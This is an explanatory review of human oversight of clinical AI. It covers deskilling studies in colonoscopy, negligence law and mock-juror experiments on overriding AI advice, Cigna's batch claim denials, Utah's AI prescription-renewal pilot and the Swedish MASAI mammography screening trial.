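Clinicians often don't find out whether the model was right, and the cases where they do are unrepresentative. If a model labels a skin lesion suspicious and the dermatologist agrees, a biopsy shows within days whether they were right. If both label it benign, nobody takes a biopsy, and a missed melanoma may be found a year later at another clinic. The dermatologist therefore learns about most of the false alarms but few of the misses. This could make dermatologists too suspicious of the model's warnings while giving them no reason to doubt its benign labels.

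Widespread use of a model does not solve the problem. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial risk score, before anyone evaluated it independently. In the later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez describes, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who received ten alerts and found one or two cases of sepsis could not have told whether the model was poor or sepsis was rare, and the patients the model missed had produced no alerts to learn from.

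Hospitals could supply some of the missing feedback by sending biopsy results and later diagnoses to the clinicians who reviewed the original outputs. To correct the imbalance, they would also have to follow up a sample of cases in which the model and the clinician found nothing.

### Loss of skill

These remedies all assume that the clinician can still judge a case without the model. That ability may decline with disuse, a process researchers call deskilling. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses proficiency in reading scans without AI. AHRQ also notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so doctors who let software write their notes may recall less about their patients and have less to check a draft against.

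*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These worries don't show that skills have declined, and most of the direct evidence on whether they do comes from colonoscopy.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. A random schedule then set which days the software was on or off. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The same 19 doctors, who had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed both sets.

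The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other factors may explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers had no data on this. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

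Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether the random schedule determined which later patients had colonoscopies without AI. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed.

The results with the software switched on are another reason for caution about blaming lost skill alone. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, slightly fewer than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite trials in which such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If lost skill were the only change, one might expect the software to make up for more of it. A change in patients or workload would have lowered detection both with and without the software.

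Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms.

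| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | On randomly chosen days, while still using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | After the AI had been removed | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | After the AI had been removed | 31.9% before, 36.3% after, not significant |
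| Okumura and colleagues | In other rooms, while still using AI in some | Maintained over three years |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Such a recovery would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill, and three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget how to find polyps. But the doctors in Okumura and colleagues' study were also still using AI and did not get worse, so timing alone cannot explain why the results differ.

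The Norwegian result does not rule out a substantial loss. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the inexperienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the experience they gained over roughly two years could have hidden some loss.

The Japanese study came from a single hospital, and its researchers included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges. Doctors with high initial detection rates improved without AI, while those with low rates stayed about the same.

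A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The difference is too large for chance to explain easily, but more patients with cancer may have been examined in the rooms without AI despite the matching.

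The evidence therefore does not establish that AI causes lasting loss of skill, even in colonoscopy. The Polish and Japanese studies are more relevant to oversight, because an overseer normally keeps using the model. If attention lapses only while the AI is available, a doctor could pass a test without it and still oversee it poorly in daily work.

AI might also teach skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

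Some lost skills may not matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Techniques improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening it. The comparison works for tasks that medicine no longer needs, but less well for oversight, because a person legally required to reject wrong outputs must keep enough skill to recognise them.

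A hospital that measures only how well clinicians perform with AI may not notice that their own judgement is getting worse, because the decline would show mainly in cases the model gets wrong. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, suggest that early-career doctors practise finding polyps both with and without AI. They interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers, who had the most experience to draw on when judging alerts, had stopped using the software.

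## Power to override, time to use it, and who bears the blame

An overseer may rightly doubt an output, have the means to reverse it, and still let it stand. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a benign thyroid cyst on ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the choice not to take a biopsy. If the endocrinologist overrides the flag and the tool turns out to be right, the patient is diagnosed late and the endocrinologist may face a lawsuit.

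The endocrinologist can disregard the output, as the AI Act requires. The Act does not address what it costs them to do so.

### What an override costs

A simple model shows how such costs affect the choice. Let $p$ be the clinician's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. Let $B$ be the value to the clinician of stopping a wrong output, $C$ the cost of overturning a correct one, and $k$ the cost of any override, such as writing a note and phoning the patient. Overriding is worthwhile for the clinician only if $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)C + k$, which means

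$$p > \frac{C+k}{B+C}$$

If $B$ and $C$ are both 1 and an override takes no effort ($k = 0$), the clinician overrides any output that is more likely wrong than right. If fear of a lawsuit doubles $C$ and paperwork raises $k$ to 0.2, the clinician has to be 73% sure the output is wrong before overriding it. If the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the overseer with $d = 2$ in the earlier signal detection example would then catch about 8 of them instead of 16. Wrongful overrides would fall from about 6 to between 1 and 2, but total errors would rise from about 40 to about 43.

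Some of this caution serves the patient, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. The extra caution from paperwork and legal exposure mainly protects the clinician. It also pushes clinicians only toward accepting flags, because they seldom have to justify accepting one.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping a record of the AI's result changes radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the others, they saw AI results that the researchers had invented, 12 of them wrong. The researchers told them before one session that the AI results would be kept on file, and before another that the results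 would not be saved. The researchers excluded from the analysis one radiologist, who had not fully believed the cover story.

Eight of the wrong results labelled a normal X-ray "abnormal". On these, radiologists asked for a CT scan 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they thought the AI result would not be saved, and 86.0% when they thought it would be. The difference between the two AI conditions was statistically significant, but with five radiologists and eight X-rays it amounts to about 2 readings out of 40. On the four cancers that the AI called normal, the radiologists missed 2.7% without AI, 26.7% when they thought the result would not be saved, and 33.0% when they thought it would be, though the difference between the last two figures could easily be chance.

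The wrong advice thus caused most of the harm, and the record added a little. Nobody could sue these radiologists over their answers, so a record might matter more in real practice. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on stored images, and it cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress.

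### Four conditions for a real choice

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who name four conditions for effective human judgement. Clinicians must know enough about the system, have time to check its output, have the authority to disagree with it, and be able in practice to step in.

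In the thyroid clinic, the endocrinologist would need to know how often the tool flags harmless cysts. They would need time to look at the nodule again, and clinic rules that let them skip a biopsy on their own judgement. If the software had already booked the biopsy, they would also need a way to cancel it.

An overseer needs all four conditions at once. If each were met in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would be met in only 66%. In practice they probably tend to fail together, for instance when a junior doctor covers several wards at night. All four would then be met in more than 66% of cases, but some shifts would have almost no effective oversight.

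*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. That ability also matters for overrides, because if a hospital has replaced its second human reader with software, a radiologist who distrusts the software has nobody else to ask.

The AI Act covers knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene fairly directly, but does not mention time.

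### Seconds per review

Few figures have been published on how long clinicians spend checking a model's outputs, but staffing limits that time. A radiologist who reads 200 films in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes to examine each film, compare it with earlier ones, consider the AI's result and write the report. Just opening a chart takes more than five minutes on average, so checking ten chart summaries against their sources would take most of an hour.

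Health insurance provides an example of professional review reduced to a signature. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected claims for tests and procedures. A program called PXDX compared each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considered the procedure acceptable. When a claim did not match, a company doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. The doctors signed in batches, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

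Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Spending a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, about six times what a full-time employee works in that period.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. The patient, himself a physician, appealed to Cigna and lost, but an outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so the doctors who signed these denials would rarely have learned of their mistakes.

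Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment, and that its reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Patients have brought class actions in California and Connecticut. In the California case, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026. They proposed extending arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action until March 2027.

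PXDX matched procedures against a list, a method any doctor could have followed, so a more interpretable model would not have fixed the review. According to the former employees, the review failed because the doctors had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it, while Cigna sent them monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared.

Such extremes should be less likely in diagnosis, because a radiologist has to look at the scan to write a report, and a treating physician usually meets the patient. The closest clinical equivalent is probably a queue of AI-drafted letters or messages, which a doctor can approve one after another without opening anything else.

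### How negligence law treats the clinician

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused the injury. A reasonable decision is not negligent even if it turns out to be wrong. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines what this means in English law. Under the 1957 *Bolam* case, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The 1997 *Bolitho* case added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

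A doctor may follow wrong advice from an AI tool. In Berz's example, the tool fails to flag a brain tumour and the doctor investigates no further. The doctor has a good initial defence if a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has recommended the tool. The defence weakens if the doctor used the tool on a type of patient for whom nobody had validated it, or ignored a warning in the manual or other clinical evidence. Berz suggests that when the consequences are grave, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further simply because the output has no discernible reason.

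Berz argues that a doctor who rejects advice that turns out to be right is not automatically negligent, even if the model is more accurate than the average doctor. The model may not be better than this particular doctor with this particular patient, and better results overall can hide worse results for a minority. Berz would recognise a duty to follow the output only if the model's use is lawful, an authoritative body has endorsed it (or the profession has come to rely on it), and the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it produced the output. Even then, the clinician could depart from the advice but would have to explain why.

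Berz quotes a 2019 prediction by Froomkin and colleagues that malpractice law would require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines were demonstrably superior.

Suppose a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a clinician 90%, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases they would disagree 140 times, and the model would be right in 95 of those. A clinician with no particular reason to doubt the model should therefore defer to it. But the clinician would be right in the other 45, and a rule that treated every rejection of the model's answer as negligent would discourage clinicians from acting on good reasons in those cases.

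The interpretability condition is the weakest part of Berz's proposal. It relies on tools such as heat maps and feature attributions, which can look sensible even when the output is wrong. If courts accepted these as reasons, a doctor might escape liability for following a wrong output just because its heat map covered the right organ. If courts instead insisted on the model's actual reasons, doctors could never have a duty to follow an opaque model, however accurate it was.

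Missing records can also affect who wins a lawsuit. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*, an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments, so the court judged the claimant's evidence more favourably. Berz expects similar reasoning when a hospital fails to keep model outputs that it had a duty to keep, and advises also recording how the clinician weighed the model's advice. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months, but a missed cancer may take years to come to light. Better records would help patients prove their cases and careful clinicians defend themselves, but would also add to the paperwork that makes overriding a model burdensome.

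### What mock jurors decide

Most American malpractice cases settle out of court and others take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a physician whose patient came to harm after the physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

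Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and physician's response | Dose given | US lay people | German physicians | German lay people |
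|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups judged the physician most harshly for rejecting the AI's advice to give the standard dose. That physician went against both the AI and normal practice, so isolating the effect of the AI's agreement requires comparing physicians who gave the same dose. Among US lay people, agreement with the AI raised the physician's rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it raised the rating by about three-quarters of a point for the non-standard dose and 0.24 points for the standard one.

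The differences are modest, and every average was above the middle of the scale. The experiment used a single cancer case, and the German physicians came from university hospitals, so they may differ from the experts whom courts appoint. The results still count against the theory that liability law discourages doctors from following AI advice. If anything, they suggest that the law gives doctors a reason to follow it.

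The effect was larger when the AI had found something that a radiologist missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist had overlooked a brain bleed. Just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

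Those participants knew that the patient had a bleed, but they did not see the many false flags that a radiologist rightly dismisses. If one scan in ten shows an infarct, about 62% of the stroke software's flags at its first setting are false. A juror who hears about a single dismissed flag may see only an ignored warning. Information about error rates can change such judgements. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

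The way the radiologist worked also affected the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. The radiologist's conclusion and the harm were the same in both versions.

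Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result is a form of cognitive forcing, which has had mixed results in clinical experiments. A hospital that adopted this practice would pay for the extra reading time and could therefore lower its legal risk without catching any more errors.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then go through unnecessary scans and worry.

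### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to cases where an automated system fails and the nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

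In the thyroid case, the provider chose the threshold for flagging a nodule, and the hospital bought the tool and set the length of the appointment, but the endocrinologist's name is on the decision. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar argument by the law professor W. Nicholson Price that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians.

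The mock-juror experiments only partly support this worry. They show that people may judge a clinician more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that was right. But participants judged the clinician's conduct and were not asked to divide blame between the clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer, so the experiments do not show that clinicians take blame that would otherwise fall on others.

Green's 2022 critique of government algorithms argues that officials adopt flawed systems and make them look acceptable by promising that a person will review their decisions, although there is little evidence that people can do this well. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's conclusion that human oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". It also cites a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did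 worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy where the AI was better than the person.

Green's argument applies unevenly to medicine. Regulators examine how medical devices perform whether or not a clinician reviews the output, and under the European Commission's draft guidelines a provider could not avoid the high-risk category by promising human review. Avoiding regulation this way is easier in the United States, where decision-support software can be exempt from device regulation partly because clinicians can review the basis of its advice. If clinicians rarely do so, patients lose the regulator's check and get little protection in its place.

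*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint in which Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that current governance makes individuals responsible and hides the role of institutions. They say human oversight fails because AI can amplify existing inequities on a large scale, a single reviewer cannot see harms that fall on particular combinations of groups, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have too many patients for continuous human oversight to be realistic. Their remedies include institutional liability, which would shift responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

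The best argument for institutional liability is that these organisations control most of the causes of failure. When a radiologist has 2.4 minutes per film, only the hospital can hire another radiologist, but it has less reason to do so if the law treats each missed error as an individual's lapse.

Employers often already pay damages for their employees' negligence, so the hospital may pay in either case. But under that rule the patient must first prove that an employee was negligent, and the lawsuit concentrates on what that person did. A claim against the hospital for its own failings would concern its staffing, training and monitoring. The AI Act could help such claims in some countries. Berz explains that German law allows damages for breach of a statute meant to protect the injured person, and that some of the Act's duties on hospitals may qualify, though the patient would still have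 to prove that the breach caused the harm.

Institutional liability could also backfire, because a hospital that fears lawsuits over dismissed flags might require its doctors to act on every one, which would take away the authority they need to override the AI. Radiologists also disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

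### The case for holding clinicians accountable

The strongest defence of clinician accountability holds even if clinicians are bad at catching a model's errors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who accept that AI already matches or exceeds doctors at some diagnostic tasks and will keep improving. But they argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept.

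Suppose the thyroid tool is right and the nodule is a small, slow-growing cancer. An 84-year-old patient with severe heart failure might still decline a biopsy because surgery could be more dangerous than the cancer. An endocrinologist who sets the flag aside for this reason is overriding a correct result. Parsons and Rodman write that departing from the technically correct answer "is often good medicine", but that a person has to be answerable for doing so.

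They also argue that accountability improves decisions, because a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. Patients seem to want a clinician who is accountable. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary.

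Accountability also gives patients someone to turn to. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who is answerable for an AI-assisted decision, have a person reconsider it, learn the reasons for it and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. Patients can make these requests of a doctor far more easily than of a device manufacturer.

Parsons and Rodman add that clinicians truly own a decision only if they still think it through themselves and have something to lose if it turns out badly. If former employees described Cigna's process accurately, its doctors would fail this test because they signed without reasoning about the patient at all.

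The defence is therefore persuasive for choices about treatment, but weaker for outputs that are either right or wrong. Whether a scan shows an infarct does not depend on the patient's values. A radiologist may still be held responsible for the reading, but caring about the patient does not help the radiologist find what the software missed.

### When the accountable person cannot detect the error

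Holding someone accountable can make them try harder, but the junior clinicians who checked GPT-4o's medical text caught no more errors when the stakes were higher. A threat of legal action also wouldn't help a physician recognise that a patient's risk score is too high.

In the signal detection model, accountability can move the overseer's threshold for overriding without improving their ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. If courts mainly punish clinicians for missing a model's errors, clinicians will override more often and reject more correct outputs. Punishing them mainly for rejecting correct outputs will make them defer more and let more errors through. Neither approach gives clinicians the knowledge, time or information they need to reduce both kinds of mistake.

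Accountability may not secure compensation either. Negligence depends on what a reasonable clinician would have done, so the harder an error is to detect, the weaker the patient's claim against the clinician. The patient may then have to show that the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault, while knowing much less about the model than either does. Berz suggests considering no-fault compensation for areas where opacity regularly makes it impracticable to establish responsibility.

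The clinician can still tell the patient what happened and arrange further care, but only once someone has found the error. When a model's accuracy declines slowly, the treating clinician is unlikely to notice the error. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues for dividing responsibility on this basis. Developers would answer for documenting a model's limits and validating its updates, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output in light of the patient's circumstances.

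## Oversight designs compared

A hospital that cannot make a model less opaque can still choose how its clinicians work with it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three ways oversight can reduce harm, in order of difficulty. In a handover, a person takes over when the model fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the model together do better than either alone. Most designs aim for only one or two of these.

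### Sign-off on every output

In the simplest design, the overseer sees a finished output, such as a letter or a proposed prescription, and must approve it before it takes effect. They can catch any error that the output, the patient's record or their own memory reveals, but the design doesn't make them check for errors. Cigna's doctors worked under this design and signed denials in an average of 1.2 seconds. Emergency doctors were also working under it when they removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements from children's discharge documents.

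Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic use an AI agent to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent is eventually supposed to work alone, but in the first of three phases a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

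Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, physicians would approve about 655 renewal recommendations in every 1,000 requests and reject about 65. The rejections suggest that physicians did not approve recommendations automatically. But the figures do not show whether the physicians or the AI were right in those cases, or how many approvals were mistakes, so they do not measure what share of the AI's errors physicians caught. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

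On 24 November 2026, the same state office published a draft law that tries to distinguish real review from a signature. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Confirming that a form is complete would not count, nor would a review by a clinician who was overloaded, rushed or given too little information to judge the output.

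The draft may change before the legislature's 2027 session. It sets no minimum review time, but it would stop a hospital from claiming meaningful review just because a doctor had signed several hundred outputs in an hour. It would also require courts to presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The hospital and the developer would not get this protection.

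A sign-off requirement alone guarantees only that a clinician's name is on the record. Sign-off catches errors when the clinician knows the patient and has time to check, but it gives the clinician no information about the model beyond its output.

### Independent reading before or after the AI

A clinician can also work out their own answer and compare it with the model's. This is cognitive forcing if the clinician has to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. The comparison exposes any error on which the two disagree, even if the clinician doesn't know how the model works, but it misses errors they share.

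Suppose again that a model errs in 5% of yes-or-no cases and a clinician in 10%, independently of each other. In 1,000 cases they disagree 140 times and are wrong together 5 times. If a third reader settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, 14 of those errors remain, for a total of 19, compared with 50 for the model alone. But if the clinician also makes half of the model's errors, the two are wrong together 25 times and disagree only 100 times, and the total rises to 35.

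The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study came close to this arrangement. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had marked it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Adding the AI as a third reader worked better than conventional double reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI as the only initial reader found about 2% fewer, which was within the study's limit for being no worse.

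Early research on language models was less promising. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual resources, and half could also consult GPT-4. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points).

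The researchers tested GPT-4 alone with a prompt they had carefully refined, but the physicians typed their own questions, so many may never have seen a complete answer from it. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians saw better answers and rejected them. The scoring also rewarded thorough lists of evidence, which a language model can produce faster than a physician with ten minutes per case. GPT-4's score came from only three runs through six cases.

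Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring, but physicians did not need to ask the AI clever questions. The researchers instructed a custom version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, then produce a table showing where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

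Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap smaller than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

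The trial suggests that Goh and colleagues' result had much to do with how physicians used the model, but it is weaker evidence for oversight. The model alone averaged 87%, so there is no sign that the physicians improved on it. The 75% was the second-opinion group's score before they saw the AI's analysis, and a second look at a case might have raised their scores even without AI. Everett and colleagues also did not report results separately for cases where the model was wrong, so the trial does not show how often physicians caught its errors. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 of the 146 second-opinion cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis, and fell in 12.

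The AI's second opinion was also not very independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the physician's input. A physician who mistakes a blood clot for pneumonia might then receive an apparently separate analysis that also favours pneumonia. A provider could reduce this problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer.

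Independent reading can therefore catch errors even when nobody understands the model, as long as the two readings are separate and someone can settle disagreements. In mammography, a consensus conference can look at the image again, but many risk scores don't allow this kind of second look. Independent reading also gives clinicians their own medical reasons for a decision, which sign-off may not, but it takes time. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case in both groups.

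### The Swedish mammography trial

A hospital can save time by giving some cases less human review than others. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few women screened have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could identify the women whose mammograms needed only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

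*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how 16 radiologists read mammograms that a neural network had given a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9. Two read each one scored 10, and the second could see the first's assessment. The radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists read the images without the marks before turning them on.

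The software labelled roughly the highest-scoring 1% as "extra high risk". Radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and they always made the recall decision themselves.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings after a mammogram that led to no cancer diagnosis. The table's interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

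| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening thus found a larger share of the cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. The workload fell by 44%, as it had in the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This result passed the trial's main test, which was that AI-supported screening should not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

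The gain in cancers found is hard to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so the group had 65 more cancers in total. Two randomly chosen groups of nearly equal size should have had about the same number. Part of the gap may be chance, and part is probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since they found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

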